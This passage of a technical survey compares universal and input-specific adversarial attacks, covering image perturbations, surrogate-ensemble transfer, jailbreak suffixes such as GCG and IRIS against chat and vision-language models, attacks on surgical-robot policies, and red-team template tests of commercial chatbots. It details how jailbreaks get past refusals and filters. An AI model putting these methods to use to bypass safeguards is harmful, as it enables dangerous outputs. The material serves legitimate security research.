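| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 47.1% | 45.5% |

The average fooling rate falls from 84% on the source network to 52% on other networks. The highest transfer rates, from 72% to 74%, are between networks of similar design (VGG-16 and VGG-19, and VGG-F and CaffeNet). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues single out the VGG-19 perturbation because it fools every other network on more than 53% of pictures, though the VGG-16 perturbation does slightly better on this measure.

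A better search improves both a perturbation's strength on its own network and its transfer to others. When Zhang and colleagues reran the 2016 algorithm on five networks, its perturbations fooled the source network on 69% of pictures on average and the other four on 40%. Their own method reached 96% and 64% with the same limit on perturbation size. The two VGG perturbations are the weakest on their own networks and the strongest on others, which looks like a tradeoff between strength and transfer, but that comparison covers only six networks.

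### Optimizing against several surrogates

The usual way to improve transfer is to average the attack's loss over several surrogate models and search for a perturbation that does well on that average. Zhang and colleagues did this with AlexNet and VGG-16. Comparing the result with their single-surrogate perturbations shows how adding a second model helps and hurts the attack.

| Surrogates | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
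|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.2% | 68.2% | 63.0% | 54.0% | 38.9% |
| VGG-16 | 49.4% | 98.4% | 94.1% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| Both | 91.4% | 96.9% | 91.3% | 66.3% | 51.5% |

Sharing one perturbation between the two surrogates lowers the fooling rate by 5.8 percentage points on AlexNet and 1.5 on VGG-16. Compared with the better single surrogate, it raises the rate by 9 points on GoogLeNet, which neither search used, but lowers it by almost 3 points on VGG-19. An attacker who knows that the target resembles VGG-16 would therefore do better with VGG-16 alone.

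The most systematic evidence on larger numbers of surrogates comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They made input-specific perturbations with an l-infinity norm of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, using between 1 and 64 surrogate classifiers, and tried to make seven other classifiers give a chosen label. The attack success rate followed

success rate = α log T + C,

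where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C are constants fitted to the results. Every doubling of T therefore adds the same number of percentage points. If one surrogate gave 20% and two gave 27%, for example, 64 surrogates would give 62%. Going from 32 to 64 would add only as much as going from one to two, at 32 times the number of extra models. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since success can't exceed 100%.

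Liu and colleagues treat transfer as a problem of generalization, with surrogates as the training data. They prove that if the surrogates are drawn independently at random from the population of models under attack, the gap in average loss between their perturbation and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Real surrogates aren't independent draws because developers reuse each other's designs and data, so Liu and colleagues treat the theorem as motivation for the formula rather than a proof of it.

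Averaging also works less well as T grows. Liu and colleagues used up to 30 surrogates and found that the gradients from different models increasingly cancelled, until their average was close to zero and the search stalled. The geometry is the same as in worked example (b), with models in place of inputs. The average of 30 perpendicular gradients of length 1 has a length of 1/√30, or about 0.18. Search methods that favour directions common to the surrogates avoided the problem.

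Universal perturbations seem to benefit from more surrogates too. Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer, an attack on CLIP, with pools of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP models, and transfer improved as the pool grew. Computing a gradient for every surrogate at every step would take a lot of computation, so X-Transfer uses only some of them. It favours those that the current perturbation fools least, but also selects some it has rarely used. The number used per step also rose, from 4 to 8 to 16, which may explain part of the improvement.

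Attackers have alternatives to using a large collection of surrogates. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses a single CLIP model but randomly rotates, rescales, shifts, flips and partly covers each perturbed picture during the search, so that the perturbation can't depend on small local details. An attacker who can query the target can also learn which surrogates resemble it. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), perturbations made with 20 equally weighted surrogates succeeded 54% of the time against VGG-19 on the first query. Adjusting the weights based on the target's outputs raised this to 96% within 50 queries per picture.

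### How much larger the budgets are

The nominal budgets in transfer studies are similar to those in white-box studies of the same kind of attack, at most about twice as large. White-box studies commonly allow an l-infinity norm of 8 or 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. Among transfer studies, Liu and colleagues allow 8, Zhang and colleagues 10, X-Transfer and *LAMP* 12, and *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) 16.

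This comparison leaves out most of the difference, because white-box attacks don't need budgets that large. DeepFool's perturbations had an average l2 norm of about 95 to 135 on two ImageNet networks. Shifting 150,000 pixel values by 8 each gives an l2 norm of about 3,100, and shifting them by 16 gives about 6,200. By this estimate, transfer studies allow about 20 to 65 times the change that a white-box attack needs. This ratio overstates how much extra change transfer itself requires, because Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues aim for a specific label while DeepFool accepts any change of label, and because an attack needn't shift every value by the full amount.

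Running one attack at many budgets and comparing its success on the source and target models would give a better estimate. *LAMP* varies the budget from 2 to 24 and finds that success rises until about 12, then changes little. For suffixes, the main GCG transfer experiments use the same 20-token length as the white-box experiments, so the loss of strength from transfer appears only as a lower success rate.

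### Suffixes that transfer and suffixes that don't

Zou and colleagues' 2023 results led many researchers to believe that a universal suffix would also work on most chat models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this on 13 open models. Meade and colleagues made three suffixes with each of three sets of surrogates that Zou and colleagues had used, all built from the Vicuna and Guanaco models. They measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies, so a suffix got no credit for requests the model would have answered anyway.

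The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but not to others. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-β, the average increase was zero. Meade and colleagues used the same requests to make and test the suffixes, so the failures can't be due to unfamiliar requests.

Developers had trained the three resistant models to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones, while most of the vulnerable models had only learned to imitate examples of good replies. Making suffixes on the resistant models didn't help. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, a larger model from the same family, and vice versa. The search was part of the problem, since three suffixes made directly on Llama-2-13B raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points.

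On models trained only to imitate examples, most suffixes that worked on the original requests also worked on new requests from five different test sets. These suffixes were universal across requests but not across models.

Huang and colleagues made 50 single-request suffixes for each of five models. They report much better transfer when the attacker picks the best suffix. The table uses the corrected column headings, and each cell gives the individual rate followed by the best universal rate.

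| Suffixes made on | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Vicuna-v1.5 | Mistral-v0.1 | Mistral-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 34% → 88% | 0% → 0% | 16% → 56% | 42% → 80% | 10% → 34% |
| Llama-3 | 0% → 0% | 2% → 18% | 12% → 84% | 44% → 94% | 8% → 26% |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 0% → 2% | 0% → 2% | 50% → 82% | 54% → 80% | 18% → 42% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 0% → 4% | 0% → 0% | 26% → 94% | 92% → 100% | 22% → 82% |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 2% → 2% | 0% → 2% | 20% → 92% | 54% → 92% | 78% → 80% |

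When suffixes are transferred from Mistral-v0.1 to Mistral-v0.2, choosing the best one raises the success rate from 22% to 82%. However, Huang and colleagues choose it by its success on the target model, which takes 2,500 queries if the attacker tries all 50 suffixes on all 50 requests. An attacker who must choose before seeing any of the target's replies would probably do worse.

How well a suffix transfers depends more on the target model than on the source model it was made on. Suffixes made on other models succeeded on at most 4% of requests on Llama-2 and 2% on Llama-3. The best suffix made on Llama-3 worked far better on Vicuna and Mistral-v0.1 than on Llama-3 itself, so a low success rate on the source model doesn't rule out a high one on other models.

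These results are compatible with those of Meade and colleagues. Both groups found almost no transfer to Llama-2. The main difference is that one group reports the average of three suffixes and the other reports the best of 50. Huang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of single-request suffixes are strongly universal and transferable. If the share were 10%, a sample of three would contain at least one such suffix only 27% of the time.

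A better objective improved transfer more than selection did. IRIS, which suppresses the refusal direction, was used to make suffixes for individual requests on Llama-3. These suffixes succeeded on 82% of the same requests on Vicuna and 90% on each Mistral model, while GCG's succeeded on 12% on Vicuna and on 44% and 8% on the two Mistral models. These models may represent refusal similarly enough for one suffix to suppress it in several of them. On Llama-2, the IRIS suffixes succeeded on only 8% of requests. Combined with a search that starts from a handwritten prompt, IRIS also produced a single prompt on Llama-3 that worked on 76% of new requests to GPT-4o.

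### Pictures that attack vision-language models

The difference between the two kinds of universality is clearest in image attacks on vision-language models, which answer text questions about pictures. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 open models to look for pictures that make a model comply with harmful requests in the accompanying text. Each picture worked on many requests to the model it was made for, but hardly at all on any other model, even one with the same vision or language component.

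They next optimized each image against a group of eight models at once. Each image worked on all eight, including on new requests, and the search took about as many steps as it did for one model. The images failed on every model outside the group. Finding one image that worked on eight models was therefore almost as easy as finding one for a single model, and transfer failed because the search found images that suited only those eight.

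Schaeffer and colleagues then tried targets that should have been easier to attack. Starting from identical components, they trained one model on a dataset and others on the same dataset plus additional data. A picture made for the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others' replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

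Attacks made with groups of eight surrogates scored nearly the maximum when each surrogate differed from the target in one detail of training, except when the target's training had an extra stage. Adding more surrogates helped only when they were already very similar to the target, so the logarithmic formula for classifiers may not hold here.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers the explanation that attacks on a model's input data can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations usually don't. If two networks compute the same function but number their internal units differently, a change to the input has the same effect on both, but a change to the fifth internal unit affects a different feature in each. An image jailbreak may resemble an attack on internal representations, because the vision component turns the picture into vectors that the language model processes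 alongside the words, and each model learns its own way of connecting vision to language.

More recent attacks on vision-language models do transfer, but they have a different goal. X-Transfer's universal perturbations cause errors in tasks such as captioning pictures and answering questions about them. *LAMP* computed universal perturbations on one model, Mantis-CLIP, where they led to wrong answers 71.9% of the time, averaged over five sets of questions. On six other models the rate was no lower, between 71.9% and 79.9%, although differences in how often each model errs without an attack could affect the comparison. Attacks with specific goals can transfer as well, at least when they are input-specific. Liu and colleagues used a group of CLIP models to make GPT-4o describe a chosen object in more than 90% of attempts.

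Attacks thus seem to transfer much more easily when they aim to make a model misread a picture than when they use the picture to make it comply with harmful requests. Many vision-language models use similar vision components, so a perturbation that misleads one component may mislead others. Making the model comply also depends on the language component and its connection to the vision component. The 2025 and 2026 results on misread pictures do not overturn the failures to transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues reported for jailbreaks.

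### Do the two kinds of universality trade off?

Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transfer less well than input-specific ones. They made both kinds on a ResNet-18, with a chosen wrong label and an l2 budget of 6, and tested them on a VGG-16 and on another ResNet-18 trained from a different random start. The result held for all ten target labels and fits their other experiment, in which input-specific perturbations contained more of the patterns that a new network can learn from.

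Chen and colleagues claim the opposite, that attacks computed over a whole dataset transfer better than attacks on single pictures. With Inception-v3 as the source network, eight input-specific methods had average success rates between 0.4% and 4.3% against other classifiers, while three generators reached between 51% and 74%. With ResNet-152 as the source, the ranges were 0.3% to 12.8% and 47% to 71%. On the source networks themselves, both kinds of attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

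Both studies aim for a specific label, so the choice of goal doesn't explain the disagreement. The way they count successes doesn't explain it either. Park and colleagues count only pictures on which the attack had already fooled the source model, which if anything favours universal perturbations, because they fail on the source model more often. Chen and colleagues count every picture, but this makes little difference because their attacks fool the source model at least 90% of the time.

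Chen and colleagues allow an l-infinity norm of 16, which permits an l2 norm about four times as large as Park and colleagues' budget. Chen and colleagues also use 1,000 labels instead of ten, and their target networks vary more in design. Both differences make it harder for an input-specific attack to produce the intended label on a new network.

The most important difference is probably what they compare. A generator is a network that produces a separate perturbation for each picture it is given. Chen and colleagues call this "instance-agnostic" because the generator needs no new optimization for each picture, but the perturbations aren't universal. Their results show that learning from many pictures helps transfer, but not that using the same perturbation on every picture does.

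Zhang and colleagues' results support the first of these points for true universal perturbations. When they increased the number of pictures used in the search from 500 to 10,000, the average fooling rate on other networks rose from 59% to 64%, and from 20% to 40% for the 2016 algorithm. A perturbation found using many pictures is less likely to depend on quirks of one picture and one network.

Universality over inputs and universality over models therefore compete only in the limited sense of the inequality, since each further constrains the same change. In the two direct tests, adding models weakened the attack only slightly, by at most 6 percentage points for two classifiers and almost not at all for eight vision-language models. There is no general rule that an attack must give up one kind of universality to gain the other. Park and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence of such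 a tradeoff, but it covers only perturbations aimed at a specific label and made on a single surrogate.

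## Attacks computed partly in advance

An attacker can do part of the work before seeing the input and the rest afterward. The advance work can produce a starting point, a set of directions to combine, a trained network or a list of finished attacks. These attacks can succeed almost as often as input-specific ones with a small fraction of the work after seeing the input, although few published comparisons give both attacks the same budget.

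Guesmi and colleagues give the offline and online parts of an attack separate time budgets, T_off and T_on. An input-specific attack has T_off = 0 and unlimited T_on, while a universal perturbation has unlimited T_off and T_on = 0. Most practical limits lie between these extremes. For example, a camera that records 25 frames per second leaves 40 milliseconds of online time per frame.

Work done in advance helps only when the online time T_on is short. If T_on is unlimited, the attacker could repeat that work online, so doing it in advance can't improve the best possible attack.

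### Starting from a stored pattern

Guesmi and colleagues' method, ROOM (real-time offline-online model), stores a perturbation that the attacker then adjusts to each picture. It finds this perturbation in four steps:

1. Take m pictures of one class, such as cats, and choose a target label, such as "dog".
2. Run an ordinary input-specific attack on each picture, which gives m perturbations.
3. Compute the correlation between every two perturbations.
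4. Keep the perturbation whose correlations with the others have the highest sum.

Suppose there are three perturbations. The first has a correlation of 0.6 with the second and 0.5 with the third, and the second and third have a correlation of 0.1. The correlations sum to 1.1 for the first, 0.7 for the second and 0.6 for the third, so the attacker keeps the first.

The method assumes that perturbations with the same source class and target label resemble each other more than other perturbations do, which Guesmi and colleagues confirmed on three datasets. The attack's strength depends heavily on which pattern is chosen. In one test on handwritten digits, the pattern with the highest sum lowered the classifier's accuracy to below 20%, while the one with the lowest sum left it as high as 90%.

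Each pattern serves only one pair of source class and target label. Covering every pair takes 90 patterns for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. The attacker also has to know the picture's class to choose the right pattern.

The online part is an existing attack with a different starting point. Guesmi and colleagues mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and clips the result if it exceeds the budget. PGD normally starts with no perturbation or random noise, but ROOM starts it with the stored pattern. They also try the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces the target label with a given confidence.

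On CIFAR-10, PGD with a stored pattern succeeded on 60% of pictures at 200 frames per second, while plain PGD reached 60% at 1.4 frames per second. On ImageNet, the corresponding speeds were 16 and 0.625 frames per second. The Carlini-Wagner attack gained less, succeeding on 67% of handwritten digits at two frames per second with a stored pattern and taking five times as long without one.

Guesmi and colleagues summarize these gains as up to 12 times faster than PGD and up to 5 times faster than Carlini-Wagner, but in their abstract they give a maximum of 90 times. The measured frame rates imply a speedup over PGD of about 143 times on CIFAR-10 and 26 times on ImageNet, so none of these summaries matches all the measurements.

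Counting steps instead of seconds gives a much smaller gain. The table shows the success rate on CIFAR-10.

| Starting point | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28.3% | 59.1% | 81.0% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Random noise | 37.9% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Stored pattern | 51.2% | 73.5% | 86.9% | 93.3% | 100% |

Starting from the stored pattern instead of from no change raises the success rate by 23 percentage points after one step, but makes no difference after 20. The attack reaches 60% success less than one step sooner, which can't explain a 143-fold difference in speed. The timed tests may have used much smaller steps.

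The stored pattern helped more on handwritten digits, where ten steps of PGD succeeded 86.3% of the time when started from the pattern, 53% from random noise and 15.1% from the unmodified image. Each step was so small that PGD needs about ten to reach the perturbation limit from the unmodified image, so part of the benefit may come from starting closer to that limit.

An attacker can also combine a stored pattern with faster gradient calculations. Guesmi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 12 frames per second. PGD had a success rate of 70% when it started from the unmodified image and 88% when it started from the stored pattern. Adding YOPO, a method that avoids most full passes through the network, raised the rate to 92%.

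### Combining stored directions

A single pattern may be a poor start for an unusual picture. Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, introduced LIMANS, which stores M universal directions d₁, …, d_M and fits only their weights to each picture:

perturbation = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_M d_M.

With M = 1, the attacker perturbs every picture in the same direction. If M equals the number of pixel values and the directions are linearly independent, the attacker can make any perturbation. As with the subspaces that Dohmatob and colleagues studied, the best possible success rate at a fixed budget can't fall as M grows.

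Input-specific perturbations often transfer poorly, and universal ones succeed less often. Patracone and colleagues designed LIMANS to avoid both weaknesses. They report that it produces effective input-specific attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that these attacks also transfer well.

An earlier version shows how such a set, known as a dictionary, is learned. Frecon, Anquetil and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, used 128 CIFAR-10 pictures to learn eight directions for attacking LeNet. Their method adjusts the directions and every picture's weights together to minimize the sum, over all pictures, of

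λ₁‖w‖₁ + λ₂‖Dw‖₂² + H.

Here D is the matrix whose columns are the directions, so Dw is the perturbation. The first term favours weights of zero, the second favours small perturbations, and H is the model's error relative to the label the attacker wants. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

For a new picture, the attacker keeps D fixed and fits eight weights instead of 3,072 pixel changes. In one example, only two of the eight weights were nonzero (0.63 and −0.78), and the resulting perturbation made the network label a frog as a deer.

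Frecon and colleagues place their attack between the two extremes. In their tests, the universal perturbation fooled the network more often than input-specific attacks did, but it was also much larger, so the result doesn't contradict the basic inequality. They also report that DeepFool often failed, which is surprising because it normally continues until the label changes.

Fitting fewer numbers doesn't make each step much faster for an attacker who uses gradients, because every step still needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. Frecon and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds per picture on a laptop. The saving is larger for a black-box attacker, who has to estimate the gradient from the model's outputs. Estimating it by changing one number at a time takes about eight queries for eight weights, compared with 3,072 for all the pixel values.

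*How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (Godfrey, 2023) confined perturbations to a fixed subspace and varied its dimension. At a fixed perturbation budget, the success rate fell significantly only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the input's dimensions (about 300 for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet). An attacker can compensate for a smaller subspace by using a larger budget, and the increase needed is predictable.

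The earlier result from Dohmatob and colleagues implies that the required l2 budget grows by a factor of about √(d/k) when the attack uses only k randomly chosen directions out of d. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, this gives the following budgets.

| Random directions | Share of all dimensions | Budget needed, compared with using all dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 55 times |
| 8 | 0.26% | 20 times |
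| 31 | 1% | 10 times |
| 307 | 10% | 3.2 times |
| 3,072 | 100% | 1 |

Standard budgets on image classifiers are many times larger than input-specific attacks need, so tripling the requirement may change the success rate very little. This would explain why Godfrey saw little loss above 10%.

Learned directions can do much better than random ones. If eight learned directions contained half of every gradient's squared length, the required budget would grow by a factor of only √2 (about 1.4), compared with 20 for random directions. A small dictionary is therefore useful only if the gradients for different pictures have a lot in common.

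The experiment by Gupta and colleagues on handwritten digits suggested that training a network to resist attacks may remove some of what the attacks have in common. In *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, Liu and Canu (2025) learned sets of directions for ordinary and robust networks and reported that the ordinary network's space was a subset of the robust network's. Both results suggest that an attacker needs a larger dictionary for a robust network. Liu and Canu also found that directions learned on one model worked on others, so the attacker may not have to learn a new dictionary for every target.

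### Training a network to produce the perturbation

An attacker can also avoid any search at attack time by using a generator, like those in the transfer experiments described earlier. During training, the attacker feeds the generator many inputs, runs the perturbed inputs through the target model, and adjusts the generator's weights to make the attack more successful. The trained generator then produces a perturbation for each new input in one pass.

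A generator that gave the same output for every input would produce a universal perturbation. A perfect generator would match the best input-specific attacks, but a real one is limited by its size and by how closely new inputs resemble its training data.

Some generators produce universal perturbations instead. The one in *NAG* (2017) models the distribution of universal perturbations for a given classifier, so an attacker can draw many different ones from it. The generator doesn't adapt them to individual images.

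*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a generator to a fixed perturbation and to PGD on the same tasks. The attacks target policies, which are networks that compute a surgical robot arm's next movement from a camera image and the arm's position. In the laboratory, the robot either moved foam from artificial flesh into a container, to imitate removing dead tissue, or pushed a needle through artificial tissue. The attacker knew the policy's weights and could alter the video the policy received.

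The table covers three policies on two tasks, with ten trials of each combination. The attacks were meant to disrupt the movement in any way.

| Attack | Tasks the robot completed, out of 60 | Time per video frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | none |
| Random noise | 40 | 0.1 ms |
| Fixed perturbation | 17 | 0.1 ms |
| Generator | 0 | 3.9 to 17.8 ms |
| PGD on each frame | 0 | 84 to 4,841 ms |

The fixed perturbation and PGD had the same kind of size limit, so the difference between 17 and 0 completed tasks, or 28 percentage points, directly measures the universality gap for these two attacks. The gap varied between policies. On the foam task, the fixed perturbation stopped π₀ in every trial, but ACT still completed six of its ten trials.

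The generator stopped the robot as reliably as PGD and was between 22 and 627 times faster. At 25 frames per second, it would keep up with every policy, while PGD would be too slow even for the smallest. However, the generator's changes had no strict size limit. Jin and colleagues instead penalized it for changes that didn't look like a shift in brightness, contrast or a similar property, and some of its changes were much larger than PGD's. On a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, its pictures scored as low as 0.68, compared with at least 0.91 for PGD. The results therefore don't show that the two attacks are equally strong under the same size limit.

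Jin and colleagues also tried to push one of the robot's joints in a chosen direction. The robot completed 20 of 60 tasks under the fixed perturbation, 2 under PGD and 1 under the generator. PGD nearly always made the robot fail, but in four of the six combinations of policy and task it moved the joint the wrong way on average. The generator moved it the right way in all six, probably helped by its looser limit.

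Heavy computation during an attack can also expose it. Nine students watched recordings of the disrupted foam task and pressed a key when something looked wrong. On average, they noticed PGD after 1.8 seconds, the generator after 5.2 and the fixed perturbation after 6.3. Jin and colleagues attribute the quick detection of PGD to its calculations, which visibly slowed the video. By the time the students reacted, the arm had strayed 43 millimetres from its normal path under the generator and about 12 under each of the other two attacks.

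Two defences left ACT's success on the foam task at 0% under the generator. Compressing the video frames as JPEG files raised success from 60% to 80% under the fixed perturbation and from 0% to 30% under PGD. Training ACT on all three attacks raised success from 0% to 20% under PGD, but lowered it from 60% to 30% under the fixed perturbation and from 90% to 30% without any attack. Each percentage comes from ten trials, so a difference of ten points is a single trial.

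Jin and colleagues reused attacks on a different model and a different task, and found that the generator depended on its training data. A generator trained against ACT still disrupted π₀ on the same task, but one trained on the foam task had limited effect on suturing. The fixed perturbation transferred poorly in both cases.

For language models, the earlier comparison of suffix generators showed that if an attacker can try many suffixes, a list of general ones can largely replace suffixes adapted to the request.

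### Trying stored attacks in turn

Huang and colleagues measured how much a stored list helps. They made 50 suffixes on Llama-3 using IRIS with a search that starts from a handwritten prompt, then tried them on HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests not used to make the suffixes. The table compares the single suffix that had done best on earlier requests with the whole list, which counts as successful if any of the 50 works.

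| Target model | Best single suffix | Any of 50 suffixes | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 88% | 100% | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 85% | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 83% | 27 |
| o1-mini | 43% | 71% | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 58% | 32 |
| Llama-3-RR | 25% | 65% | 40 |

Llama-3-RR is a version of Llama-3 with extra training against jailbreaks. The list helped most on the models that resisted the single suffix best, partly because the single suffix left more room for improvement on them. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

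To judge whether 50 suffixes should have achieved more, one can compare the results with a list of independent suffixes. If each of k suffixes succeeds on a share p of requests, and success with one says nothing about success with another, then a request resists all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The list therefore covers a share

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 10%, five suffixes would cover 41% of requests and 50 would cover 99.5%. Actual lists usually cover less because suffixes tend to fail on the same difficult requests.

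The p in this formula has to be the average success rate of the suffixes in the list, because the best suffix's rate doesn't determine whether they overlap more or less than chance predicts. If p is the best rate for Llama-3-RR, 25%, the formula predicts that 50 suffixes cover practically every request, so the observed 65% looks like strong evidence of overlap. But if the other 49 suffixes each worked on only 1% of requests, the average would be 1.48%, and 50 independent suffixes would cover about 54%. The observed 65% would then mean that the suffixes overlapped less than chance predicts.

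If independent suffixes have different success rates, their exact coverage is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k). The simpler formula, applied to their average rate, never gives a higher value, so measured coverage below that value is evidence that the suffixes overlap.

For o1-mini, Huang and colleagues list 538 successes, 1,023 attempts blocked by a filter and 939 refusals by the model. The total of 2,500 matches 50 suffixes each tried on 50 requests, apparently those from AdvBench, and the estimated average success rate is 21.5%. On AdvBench, the best suffix succeeded on 54% of requests, and for 88% of requests at least one suffix on the list succeeded.

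If the 50 suffixes succeeded independently at their average rate of 21.5%, together they would cover more than 99.99% of requests. They covered 44 of the 50 requests, or 88%, which is about what nine independent suffixes would cover. The best suffix got 48 of the 50 requests past the filter, so the filter seems to respond mainly to the suffix. The suffixes probably tend to fail on the same requests because the model itself refuses those more firmly.

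The choice of judge also matters more with a list. On HarmBench, the increase for o1-mini was from 43% to 71% according to the benchmark's own classifier, but from 36% to 86% according to Llama Guard 2. Each additional attempt gives a judge another chance to mistake a refusal for a success. If a judge made this mistake on 1% of refusals, independently on each attempt, it would count about 40% of requests refused on all 50 attempts as successes.

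The attack with the best single suffix doesn't necessarily provide the best list. On o3-mini, one IRIS suffix succeeded on 66% of AdvBench requests and the full IRIS list on 78%. The best single suffix from SCAV, an earlier attack that also uses the model's internal activations, succeeded on only 40%, but the SCAV list succeeded on 80%. A list covers more requests when its suffixes work on different ones. For example, if suffix P works on requests A, B, C and D, Q on A, B and C, and R on E and F, the best pair is P and R, even though Q works on more requests than R.

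This favours choosing the items of a list together. *A Theoretically Grounded Extension of Universal Attacks from the Attacker's Viewpoint* describes an algorithm that jointly learns a set of universal perturbations for images, with a bound on how well they fool a model on unseen images.

An attacker with a list of 50 suffixes makes at most 50 queries per request, and fewer if they stop at the first success. On o1-mini, an attacker who starts with the best suffix would use one query for 54% of requests, between 2 and 50 for another 34%, and 50 for the 12% where every suffix fails. The average is between 7 and 24 queries per request, and the attacker must also judge each reply.

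The table below lists the designs alongside the two extremes. The success figures come from different models, tasks and budgets, so only the three rows from Jin and colleagues can be compared with each other.

| Design | Offline cost | Stored items | Online cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation (Jin and colleagues) | One search over all recorded frames | 1 perturbation | 0.1 ms per frame | Robot completed 17 of 60 tasks, down from 43 |
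| Stored starting point (Guesmi and colleagues, CIFAR-10) | One input-specific attack on each of m pictures, for each pair of labels | 1 pattern per pair, 90 for all pairs | 5 ms per picture | 60% |
| Dictionary (Frecon and colleagues, CIFAR-10) | About 0.5 seconds per training step | 8 directions | 1.5 seconds per picture | Between universal and input-specific attacks in both fooling rate and size |
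| Generator (Jin and colleagues) | Training a network on recorded frames | 1 network | 3.9 to 17.8 ms per frame | Robot completed 0 of 60 tasks, with a looser size limit |
| Stored list (Huang and colleagues, HarmBench) | 50 suffix searches on Llama-3 | 50 suffixes | Up to 50 queries per request | 58% to 100% on six models |
| Input-specific attack (Jin and colleagues) | None | None | 84 to 4,841 ms per frame | Robot completed 0 of 60 tasks |

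## Red-team tests of deployed systems

Developers of commercial chatbots keep the weights secret and surround the model with filters. Most of the experiments described so far left out these obstacles. In tests of these systems, jailbreaks that work on many forbidden requests are much rarer than those that work on only a few, and in a July 2026 comparison, two of four leading models resisted every reusable template. Few of these tests measure how hard it is to get a single forbidden answer, so most can't measure the universality gap.

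### What counts as a universal jailbreak

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. They call a jailbreak universal if it is a reusable template that works on most forbidden requests in one domain, such as explosives or cyberattacks. The optimized suffixes described earlier are one kind of universal jailbreak, but many current templates are written in ordinary language.

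In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Davies (2025) explains why developers take universal jailbreaks more seriously than a single forbidden answer. Harmful projects usually require many exchanges with the model, and a universal jailbreak reliably gets accurate answers throughout. The attacker also has to find it only once and can share it with others, as with universal triggers.

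Adam Gleave, chief executive of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that having to find a separate jailbreak for every question is enough to deter many attackers. He judges universality one domain at a time because people who write ransomware seldom build bombs, so a template that works only for cyberattacks is all some attackers need. But he thinks universal jailbreaks may get too much attention, since one targeted answer about a key step in making a weapon could do a lot of harm.

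### 1,500 templates against four models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack templates against the leading models of four companies for FAR.AI. They built the templates from 67 building blocks, such as fictional settings, personas and text encodings, most of them adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 templates at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

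The test used 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests asked for dangerous technical details without mentioning a purpose, and the other half made the harmful intent plain. Trying every template on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so Timm and colleagues filtered the templates in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

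| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage uses only 60,000 prompts per model and rejects few effective templates. A template that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing, and one that works on 10% has about a 0.5% chance. Templates that passed all three stages counted as universal jailbreaks.

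The last column of the next table shows how many of the 360 requests each model answered without any jailbreak when Timm and colleagues asked ten times.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one by random search | Plain requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 1 |
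| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists | 1 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random templates and 77% of the expert's templates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 1.8% and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, but the expert's pool was half as large. An expert template was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The expert's templates did well in the same domains where random templates did, so the expert mostly found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses.

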